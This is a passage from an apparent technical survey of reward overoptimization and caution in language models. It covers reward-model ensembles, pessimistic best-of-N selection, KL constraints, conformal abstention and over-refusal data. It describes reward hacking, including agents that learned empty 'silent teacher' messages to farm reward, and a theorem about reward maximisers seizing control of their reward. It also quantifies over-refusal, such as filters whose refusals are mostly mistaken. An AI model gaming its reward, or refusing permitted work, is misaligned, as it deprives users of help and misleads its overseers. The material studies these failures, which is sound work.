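Both methods are subject to the optimizer's curse, because the highest of many scores tends to be an overestimate. When scores keep rising while quality falls, researchers call it reward hacking. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove under simplifying assumptions that the average true quality of best-of-N responses changes direction at most once as N grows. In the familiar pattern, it rises to a peak and then falls.

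Optimisation also produces responses unlike those the reward model learned from. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes. Within each group, the models differed only in the random seeds used for pretraining and fine-tuning. Their accuracy on ordinary test data varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But on two of the tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. The researchers also tracked agreement during reinforcement learning on the summarisation task, and it fell further as training went on.

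### Combining several reward models

This disagreement can serve as a warning, much as disagreement between world models does in MOPO and MOReL. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes three ways to combine the scores R₁, …, R_K that an ensemble gives to a response:

- **Mean:** μ, the average score. This isn't cautious, because one model's large overestimate raises the average.
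- **Minimum:** the lowest of the scores. This prevents an overestimate as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response.
- **Variance penalty:** μ − λσ², where σ² is the variance of the scores and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from a distributional reward model, which gives each response a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single score. They imagine an adversary who can replace that distribution with a worse one but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The response's reward under the adversary's best choice is

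−β × ln(average of e^(−r/β) over the distribution).

This approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks toward 0. If the distribution is normal, it equals the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

Suppose five reward models give response A scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and all give response B a score of 1.5. B scores 1.5 under every rule, and A scores as follows:

| Rule | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
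|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 1/(2β) | 1.75 | −0.50 | −3.00 |
| Distributional rule | 1.78 | −0.42 | −1.20 |
| Minimum | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |

At β = 10 the two intermediate rules choose A, and at the smaller values they choose B. When β is 0.5, the variance penalty puts A below the lowest score that any model gave it, though no weighted average of the five scores could be that low. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives little information about the distribution's shape beyond its mean and variance. Even a variance estimate from five scores has a typical error of about 71%.

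Uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself imply pessimism. Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian reading of the training objective reverses the signs in the formula, so uncertainty raises a response's reward. At β = 1, A would then score 2.78. The designer has to decide to guard against overestimated rewards, for example because optimisation favours the responses that have them.

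Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the strict minimum did worse in practice than the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation. Combining scores by their minimum or median requires the models to score on a common scale. Adding 5 to all of one model's scores for a prompt leaves its predicted preferences unchanged, but could stop its score from ever being the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained their preference-based models to keep the sum of each pair's scores close to zero.

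Ensembles take extra memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes a measure of uncertainty that needs less of both. Another option is to keep one network and put a probability distribution over the weights of its last layer, which gives a mean and a variance for the reward in a single pass.

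### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking compared with single reward models, and that varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying only the fine-tuning seed. Neither kind of ensemble eliminated the problem, because all five members sometimes made the same mistake. Language models trained to write factual summaries made them too short, those trained for summary quality made them too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts.

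Using models from different developers may not be enough either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which four language models from different families judged solutions to school maths problems, and the average of their judgements was the reward. Accuracy improved at first but fell with longer training, while the average judgement kept rising.

Averaging does have a theoretical justification. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains on a learned reward carry over to the true reward if the two are close on the base model's responses, and uses this to explain why ensembles help. But averaging cancels only the errors that differ between models. If J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

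σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

At a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only about two.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses this formula to study how search exploits the remaining error. It proves that if the errors are well-behaved and the scores have no constant bias, the top score among K candidates overstates that candidate's quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v bounds the spread of the average error. If v is 0.5, the limit is about 1.7 for 16 candidates and 2.4 for 256.

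They also prove that no method can detect a shared error from the scores alone. Suppose every model gives a response 3 points. The response may deserve 3, or it may deserve 1 and every model may overrate it by 2. The scores and the disagreement are identical in both cases, so a variance penalty cannot correct the error. Telling the cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answer. A single stronger judge is not enough without assumptions about its own errors, because noise in its ratings cannot be distinguished from an error that all the other models share. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside judges with independent errors can remove this effect.

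### Why best-of-N gets worse as N grows

Pessimism can also limit how extensively a system searches. Suppose half of a model's responses to a maths problem are wrong and score 0.2, and 49.9% are right and score 0.8. The remaining 0.1% are wrong but score 1, perhaps because they are long and sound confident. Best-of-N returns an overrated response whenever its sample contains one.

| N | Returns a right answer | Returns an overrated answer |
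|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 8,192 | 0.03% | 99.97% |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound with the same shape. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the base model's responses. Let C measure how far a good comparison policy departs from the base model, as the average of the ratio between their probabilities for each response. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-N loses at most

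C/N + √(N × ε²)

in expected true reward. The first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows because best-of-N can make a rare response up to N times as likely, including one that the reward model badly overrates. The number N controls both the amount of search and the amount of caution, so a designer can't increase one without reducing the other.

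Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two by adding a caution parameter, β:

1. It draws N responses and scores them.
2. It finds the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the responses equals 1. That expression is each response's weight.
3. It goes through a set of N sampled responses, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. This is rejection sampling. The constant of proportionality is the reciprocal of the weight that a response with the maximum possible score would have.
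4. If it accepts none, it returns one extra draw from the base model.

A response's weight is roughly the factor by which the algorithm multiplies its probability. With β = 0.1 in the maths example, the cutoff is about 0.6, right answers have a weight of 2 and overrated ones a weight of 4. With a large sample, the algorithm therefore returns a right answer 99.6% of the time and an overrated one 0.4%. Taking 8,192 samples instead of 1,000 barely changes these figures, because the weights depend on the scores and β, not on the number of samples.

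The guarantee depends on β. Once N is large enough for the chosen β, the loss stays below a fixed multiple of

√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β

however much N grows. Huang and colleagues call this property scaling-monotonic, but it doesn't mean that every increase in N helps or even does no harm. If the algorithm starts out better than the bound, its performance can fall as N grows, just not below the level that the bound guarantees. A poor choice of β can also make that level useless. In the maths example, any β below 0.0002 would make the algorithm return only overrated answers once the sample is large. The ideal β depends on C and ε, which the designer may not know.

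With the ideal β, the loss is proportional to ε, and no algorithm can improve on that in general by more than a constant factor. The best general guarantee for best-of-N is proportional to ε^(2/3), even with the ideal N. If ε is 0.01, the best-of-N guarantee is about 0.046 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants.

Huang and colleagues compared InferenceTimePessimism with best-of-N at N = 8,192, using the language model Phi-3-Mini. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, best-of-N with the smallest reward model was 5.6% less accurate than the base model, while InferenceTimePessimism was 0.9% more accurate. With the largest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism 12.4%. Many of the differences across their tests were not statistically significant. They also used the best β for InferenceTimePessimism but did not tune N for best-of-N.

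### Is best-of-N really suboptimal?

Tuning N makes a large difference. In the maths example, best-of-10 is right 98.9% of the time, almost as often as the pessimistic algorithm. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that the earlier result made best-of-N look worse than it is. Adam Block also co-wrote the earlier paper.

Another paper replaces expected reward with the win rate, the chance that a judge prefers the chosen response to one from a comparison model. It measures the reward model's error by how often the model misranks pairs of typical responses. By these standards, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the algorithm of Huang and colleagues can do far worse than the best available method. The two papers don't formally contradict each other, because the lower bound for expected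 reward relies on rare responses that have large effects on the average but barely change a win rate.

Sriraman and Block argue that win rates fit the evidence better, since people usually compare responses and never observe a numerical true reward. That is a good reason to use win rates for chat or creative writing, but they omit how bad a loss is, which matters for safety. A slightly worse response and a disastrous one each count as one loss.

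In both papers, best-of-N becomes unsafe when N is too large. Sriraman and Block's remedy is simpler than rejection sampling. It draws N responses and returns one at random from the highest-scoring fraction 1/M. The designer still has to choose M, but with M = 10 in the maths example, the method returns an overrated answer about 1% of the time however large N becomes.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

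Limiting how much selection can favour any one response restricts good rare responses as much as bad ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead estimate how unfamiliar each response is to the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses. The network's prediction error should be larger on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward and pick the response with the highest result. Like a lower confidence bound, this score includes a penalty for uncertainty, but there is no proof that the penalty is at least as large as the reward model's error in real use.

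They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to generate up to 512 responses per problem and trained the small network only on responses to GSM8K training problems. The table gives accuracy at the best N and at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
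| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The paper reports that the cautious method's peak accuracy on GSM8K is, in relative terms, 4.2% higher than the reward model's peak accuracy and 15.5% higher than the reward model's final accuracy. At N = 512, the cautious method leads by 9.6 percentage points.

On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked best, so the penalty helped there mainly by overriding a bad reward model. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000. The penalty moved that solution to 996th, probably because it didn't follow the required answer format, and moved a short, correct solution in the right format from 976th to first. Some of the gain may come from learning what a properly formatted answer looks like.

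The penalty also depends on what the small network is trained to predict. When Yu and colleagues used the outputs of a random network as the target, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% when the target was the reward model's activations. Larger predictors matched the activations more closely but were slightly worse at selecting responses, apparently because they also predicted the activations for unusual responses well.

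### The KL penalty as a form of caution

In reinforcement learning, developers commonly limit reward hacking by keeping the trained model close to a reference model. They maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model).

The KL divergence here is the average of ln(p/q) over the trained model's responses, in nats, where p and q are the probabilities of a response under the trained model and the reference model. If the trained model always gives the same response, the divergence is ln(1/q). A limit of 10 nats therefore allows the trained model to always give a response that has a 1 in 22,000 chance under the reference model, and a limit of 20 nats allows this for a response with a 1 in 485 million chance.

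The KL penalty is infinite for any behaviour to which the reference model gives a probability of exactly 0, so it rules that behaviour out. For rare behaviour, it is much weaker than the χ²-divergence penalty behind InferenceTimePessimism, which grows with the ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference model's, instead of the logarithm of that ratio. Making a 1-in-22,000 response certain incurs a KL penalty of 10 nats and a χ² penalty of about 11,000. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the KL penalty does nothing to correct the reward model's errors. It also discourages real improvements on the reference model.

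Cohen and colleagues identify a deeper problem in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. The reference model only imitates the people whose behaviour the developer trusts. Suppose those people never take some action, but the reference model gives it a probability of 1% because it had too little data to rule the action out. A trained model that matches the reference model exactly will take the action 1% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 0, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

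Their theorem shows how a reward maximiser could exploit this. The imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable model of its demonstrators and gives more weight to shorter programs. Let E be a simple event that has never happened. For every model of the demonstrators, there is an altered copy that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. No amount of data from before E can distinguish the two.

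If the change adds Δ bits to a program, the altered copies together keep at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. Once E happens, the agent can switch to the reward-maximising behaviour with a total divergence of about 0.69 nats per added bit, or 14 nats if Δ is 20. This total covers the rest of the agent's life, because the altered copies predict everything it does after the switch. The divergence is small when E, the reward function and a related number in the proof all have short descriptions, and it doesn't depend on how the demonstrators would really behave after E.

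Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem also uses an altered copy of the true world, but with the opposite result, since the copy makes a pessimistic agent avoid E.

More training data helps very little. It helps only when simple events that had never happened before occur in it, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem matters for safety if near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, such as seizing control of the reward. Because the theorem concerns an ideal predictor that no computer can run, the researchers tested part of the argument on a real language model.

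### The silent teacher

In the experiment, the agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and the language model Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, another program rated how positive it was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Mixtral's base model also served as the reference, and the agent had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence from it for the whole conversation. This limit is stricter than the usual penalty per token.

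The agents learned to send empty messages as the teacher, because these tended to draw empty replies from the student, which the rating program scored as neutral, at 0.5. Silent exchanges are short, so the agents could collect many of these rewards. The agent allowed 20 nats of KL divergence from the base model also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. Most of the divergence came at the start of the conversation. After a few silent turns, the base model itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no further divergence.

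GPT-3.5-turbo then compared transcripts and judged the base model's teacher better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons, and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. It preferred the 10-nat agent's teacher to the 20-nat agent's in 82.3%, so a larger budget for pursuing reward made the teacher worse.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the 10-nat agent was further from human behaviour than its budget suggests. Lengthening the conversation under the same total KL budget lowered the average KL per token but did not make silence less frequent, so they advise developers to watch the total divergence.

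The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent using a small budget to push an imitator into simple behaviour that its demonstrators would be unlikely to show. It doesn't show that near-optimal behaviour is generally simple, which the theorem also requires, and the resulting behaviour, a silent teacher, is far from catastrophic. The evidence comes from one artificial task with a crude reward, and the agents were too weak to test the more serious predictions.

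### Constraining to a pessimistic imitator

The proposed repair is to replace the ordinary imitator with the pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it. As long as the true model is among them, no action gets a higher probability than the demonstrator would give it. Lowering the reference probabilities can only raise the KL divergence, so

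KL(agent ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(agent ‖ demonstrator).

An agent that stays within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never take an action, that action has probability 0, and the agent cannot take it under any finite limit. Altered copies can no longer make bad behaviour permissible, because one plausible model that rules out an action is enough to block it. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

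When the plausible models disagree, the pessimistic probabilities add up to less than 1, and an agent that still acts uses up part of its budget to cover the shortfall. If they add up to 0.7, each step uses at least 0.36 nats, so 56 such steps would use up a 20-nat budget. The agent therefore needs the option of asking for help or declining to act. Cohen and colleagues also accept that ruling out radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a very capable system achieves.

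When the researchers wrote in 2024, they had no tractable version to test. Ordinary language model training produces one predictor that fits the data well on average, but it doesn't identify the plausible alternatives. An ensemble might stand in for those alternatives, but the researchers were reluctant to recommend one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

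Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, have since made a similar rule work for a different purpose. Their algorithm, PEPO, divides a set of human or AI preferences into parts and trains a version of the language model on each. It then favours responses that are likely under every version, by taking the lowest adjusted probability that any version gives each response and rescaling the results. To generate a response, it samples one from a single version and accepts it more often when the other versions also give it a high probability.

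For problems with finitely many prompts and responses, PEPO provably needs data covering only one good policy. The experiments used a faster approximation that trains each version of the model on part of the data and combines the versions token by token. It beat the initial Llama model in 76.1% of comparisons and the initial Mistral model in 87.2%, while the better of two other pessimistic methods won 70.7% and 82.8%. Adding more versions eventually worsened results for two of the models tested, because each version had less data to learn from.

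PEPO doesn't provide the safety guarantee that Cohen and colleagues wanted. It learns which responses people prefer, not what a trusted person might do, and its rescaling removes the missing probability that an agent would use to decide when to ask for help. Its versions are small modifications of the same pretrained model, so they may share the kinds of errors Eisenstein and colleagues found in reward models.

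## Refusal and abstention in language models

A language model can also be cautious by declining to answer. Abstention means declining because the answer may be wrong, and refusal means declining because the request may lead to harm. More knowledge can lower the risk of error while raising the risk of harm. For example, a model that learns more chemistry makes fewer mistakes about explosives, so it has less reason to abstain, but it has more reason to refuse because its correct answers are more useful to someone building a bomb.

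### The refusal threshold

Suppose a request will lead to harm with probability p. Answering brings a benefit B if the request is harmless and costs H if it is harmful, while refusing is worth 0. The average value of answering is (1 − p)B − pH, so the model should refuse when

p > B/(B + H).

If B is 1, the threshold is 1% when H is 99 and 0.01% when H is 9,999. H should include only the harm that a refusal would prevent. That harm is small for instructions that anyone can find in a library.

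This rule isn't pessimistic in itself, because it compares averages. The threshold is low because H is large. A system that follows the rule can be pessimistic only in how it estimates p, for example by using the highest plausible probability of harm, as Bengio and colleagues' 2024 guardrail does.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Abstention has a similar threshold. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses w points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model should answer only if its probability c of being right is greater than w/(1 + w). With w = 9, the threshold is 90%.

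Many tests don't penalise wrong answers, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns more on average than an admission of ignorance. Developers who choose between models by these scores will tend to favour models that guess. Raising the penalty helps only if the model has some measure of how likely it is to be right, such as how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly.

### Abstaining with a guaranteed error rate

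Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, turn this agreement into a rule for abstaining. For each question, the main version works as follows:

1. The model generates several answers.
2. The same model compares the answers and counts how many of the others match each one.
3. The answer with the most matches becomes the candidate. If its number of matches is below a threshold λ, the system says "I don't know". Otherwise it gives the candidate.

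To set λ, they use conformal calibration, which chooses a threshold from a set of n questions with known answers. For a target error rate α, the method picks the lowest λ for which

(wrong answers given + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Suppose there are 199 calibration questions, ten generated answers to each, a target of 5% and four thresholds to choose from:

| Matches required | Questions answered | Wrong answers given | (Wrong + 1)/200 |
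|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 50 | 25.5% |
| 4 | 150 | 21 | 11% |
| 6 | 120 | 9 | 5% |
| 8 | 80 | 3 | 2% |

The method requires six matches. The extra 1 in the formula counts the next question as an error, which is a mild form of pessimism. With 999 calibration questions, it adds about 0.1 percentage points to the estimated error rate, whereas Hoeffding's margin at 95% confidence would add about 3.9.

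The guarantee is that the system will give a wrong answer to a new question with probability at most α. Abstentions count as successes, so the share of given answers that are wrong can exceed α. In the example, 9 of the 120 answers are wrong, or 7.5%. A system with a 5% target that answered only a tenth of all questions could be wrong in half its answers.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. For a stronger guarantee, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues split the calibration data into parts, calibrate on each and use the most cautious threshold. With three parts and a 5% target, the designer can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 13.6%. To get a 5% limit at the same confidence, the designer would need a target of about 1.8%.

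The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Questions drawn independently from one unchanging source meet this condition. Suppose a system gives wrong answers to 2% of familiar questions and 20% of obscure ones. If a tenth of the calibration questions are obscure, the overall error rate is 3.8%, which is below a 5% limit. If half of users' questions are later obscure, the rate rises to 11%, even with the same model and threshold. The guarantee also covers only the overall rate, so even before the change, someone who asked only obscure questions would have received wrong answers to about 20% of them.

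Agreement between sampled answers can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time. Calibration counts these errors, but raising the agreement threshold doesn't remove them. If the model gave unanimous wrong answers to 6% of the calibration questions, it could meet a 5% error target only by abstaining from every question.

In experiments with Google's Gemini Pro, the method kept the error rate within its limit on several question-answering datasets. On a dataset with long answers, it abstained much less than methods based on the probability the model assigns to its answer. That probability depends heavily on an answer's length, so it is a poor indicator of whether a long answer is correct. On short trivia answers, the two approaches performed about equally well. An automatic grader judged whether each answer matched a reference answer, so the guarantee depends on the grader's accuracy.

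### Answers from supplied documents

In many systems, a language model answers from documents that a search program supplies, and it has to recognise when they can't support an answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this by introducing defects into questions that leading models had answered correctly, or into the accompanying documents. For example, a document might give a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million, or omit the chief executive's name when the question asks for it. Some changes were mild enough that a competent model should still answer, so the test could also detect excess caution.

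The models had to either answer each question or decline with a code that identified the defect. On questions about a single document, Claude-4-Sonnet did best, declining for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases where it should have declined. On questions that drew on several documents, DeepSeek-R1 did best with 47.4%, and Claude-4-Sonnet scored 36.1%. These scores understate how often the models declined when they should have, because declining for the wrong reason counted as a failure. Some test items were also faulty. A human expert approved 93.1% of a sample from the single-document test and 88.3% of a sample from the multi-document test.

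A low rate of missed refusals can be misleading. On single documents, GPT-4o failed to decline only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it declined more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. The models' stated confidence was also unreliable. They reported maximum confidence in more than 73% of responses, although their accuracy was between 40% and 69%.

Muhamed and colleagues found that neither larger models nor longer reasoning improved this ability, though training methods did affect it. They tested more than 30 models, all from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't cover models from late 2026.

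### Why most refusals can be mistakes

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter can refuse mostly harmless ones. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests:

| | Blocked | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| All | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

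About 95% of the refusals are mistaken. Cutting the error rate on harmless requests from 2% to 0.2% would still leave about two-thirds of refusals mistaken.

A blocked request has a 4.5% chance of being harmful, which is above the 1% threshold for B = 1 and H = 99, so the filter is not necessarily too cautious. At those values, it gives up 1,998 units of benefit to prevent 9,405 units of harm. It breaks even when preventing one harm is worth about 21 helpful answers.

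Filters on a recent model show the same problem. When the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its filters passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the release, puts the share at about 5% of a typical user's queries. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, at least 98% of the transferred requests would be harmless. The commentary urges Anthropic to reduce the share to 1% and then 0.1%, but accepts its decision to prioritize catching harmful requests. It also argues that users should compare Fable 5 with having only Opus, not with having an unfiltered model, because they would not have access to the stronger model without the filter.

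Refusals affect some subjects more than others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the evaluator Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another evaluator, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. An average refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how much refusals hinder a biologist. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. In the second set, a justified refusal scores no better than a wrong answer.

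### How models learn to refuse

Developers can teach a model to refuse harmful prompts by adding examples of them, paired with refusals, to its training data. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, cite earlier work in which training on a dataset with about 5% refusals was often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

Lu and colleagues trained three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. The two larger models then rejected more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest rejected more than 75%. But the models also rejected over 20% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program).

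A training step that makes a model more likely to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse a second, roughly in proportion to how similarly the two prompts affect the model's parameters. Lu and colleagues found that this similarity was high between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes and stayed high throughout training, so refusal rates for both rose together. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing an ordinary prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training.

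Adding a single word to a prompt can make a model much more likely to refuse. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took prompts from a harmful set that all eight tested models had answered, and added one alarming but unrelated word to the end of each. Refusal rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. In a separate test, they used harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. Appending the words most strongly associated with refusal made its refusal rate 37 points higher than appending neutral words did. The model generally treated the added word as part of the request.

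Ordinary word choice also affects refusal. Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that the models refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. The synonym kept the request's meaning, so the probability of harm had not changed.

A system with explicit hypotheses might weigh whether a person asking about fuses is a hobbyist or a bomber. A seemingly irrelevant word would change its decision only if the word made the bomber hypothesis more plausible. A designer could also inspect the weight on each hypothesis to see which one had caused a refusal. Training a model on example refusals doesn't produce a list of weighted hypotheses or require the model to calculate p or H.

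A pessimistic system is most cautious where it has little evidence, whereas a model trained on refusals is most cautious where a request resembles the harmful examples in its training data. The model may therefore answer a new kind of dangerous request that doesn't resemble those examples, even though a pessimistic system would be cautious about it.

### Training on reasons instead of refusals

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trace part of the problem to stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". They split the refusals in a training set into this opening statement and the reason that followed, then trained copies of several models on different combinations of these parts, using 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples for each copy.

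The table shows how often two of the models complied with harmful prompts from MaliciousInstruct and with harmless look-alikes from XSTest:

| Training responses | Llama, harmful | Llama, harmless | Mistral, harmful | Mistral, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and reason | 2% | 39% | 0% | 49% |
| Statement only | 2% | 48% | 1% | 56% |
| Reason only | 6% | 71% | 6% | 75% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 5% | 80% | 8% | 83% |

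Removing the stock phrase greatly reduced over-refusal but slightly increased compliance with harmful prompts. On AdvBench, another set of harmful prompts, Llama's compliance stayed at 2% when Kim and Kim kept only the reason, while Mistral's rose from 1% to 4%. On prompts designed to get around safety training, models trained on the reason alone did about as well as those trained on both the phrase and the reason.

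Whether dropping the statement is worthwhile depends on how common each kind of request is. For Llama, dropping it raised compliance by 32 points on harmless look-alikes and by 4 points on MaliciousInstruct. If B is 1 and H is 99, dropping it is worthwhile when look-alikes are more than about 12 times as common as harmful requests. We can't tell whether they are from benchmarks that contain similar numbers of each.

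When Kim and Kim moved the statement from the beginning of the response to the end, Llama's compliance rose from 39% to 60% on harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, and from 2% to 4% on MaliciousInstruct. A model that learns to begin every refusal with the same few words may learn to produce them in response to a prompt's wording, before it has generated any reason for refusing. Reasons that named the requested action worked better than generic ones, perhaps because they tied the refusal to that action.

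Before the usual safety training, Lu and colleagues train the model to give harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes more distinct internal representations, so that later training on refusals should spread less from one group to the other. They report less over-refusal on several benchmarks, with the safety gains preserved and little loss of general ability. But they used 250 look-alikes from XSTest in this stage and also tested on XSTest, so the other benchmarks are better evidence that the method works on unfamiliar prompts.

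Both studies used models with at most 9 billion parameters in their main experiments and trained them on small safety datasets. Commercial models go through much longer training, so the size of the effect could be quite different in them.

### What recent system cards report

A developer can reduce over-refusal by raising the threshold for refusal, but this lets more harmful requests through. Making the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can reduce both errors. The system cards that companies publish with their models contain examples of both patterns.

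In cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, by contrast, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable responses to harmful single-message requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 usually responded safely to harmful single-message requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

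OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, and was less likely to refuse harmless requests or attach excessive warnings to its answers. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark from difficult conversations that earlier models had handled imperfectly, so its error rates don't show how often ordinary users are refused. OpenAI also ran these safety tests without the separate safeguards used in deployment, so they would miss mistaken refusals that a filter like the one on Fable 5 could add.

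The card also says that OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests with both legitimate and harmful uses when the company has flagged the user as potentially high risk. OpenAI sets stricter limits for users under 18 on topics such as eating disorders and dangerous activities. In terms of the threshold, a warning sign about the user raises p, and a more vulnerable user raises H. Either can justify refusing a request that the model would otherwise answer, but a user flagged by mistake is then repeatedly refused legitimate requests.

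These results don't give a common measure of over-refusal across companies, because each company chooses its own prompts and judges responses by its own policies. OpenAI warns that even its own scores are generally not comparable with those in its earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

### Alternatives to outright refusal

The threshold described so far applies to a model that must answer fully or not at all. In August 2025, OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* introduced a method that relaxes this constraint. In its example, a user asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user could be preparing for a holiday or building explosives, and the model can't tell which from the question alone.

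Safe-completion training judges the response instead of trying to guess the user's intent. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI penalises any response that violates its safety policy, with larger penalties for more serious violations. Among responses that comply with the policy, it rewards the more helpful ones. This leads to three kinds of response:

- The model answers a harmless request in full.
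- For a request with both legitimate and harmful uses, it gives only the information that the policy permits.
- For a request that it can't fulfil safely, it clearly refuses and, where possible, suggests a safe alternative.

A partial answer can be the best choice over a wide range of probabilities of harm. Suppose a full answer has a benefit of 1 if it is harmless and a loss of 99 if it is harmful, as before, while a partial answer has a benefit of 0.6 and a loss of 5. The full answer is best when the chance of harm is below about 0.4%, refusal is best above about 10.7%, and the partial answer is best in between. A model that could only answer fully or refuse would start refusing at 1%, so it would refuse many requests for which a partial answer was better.

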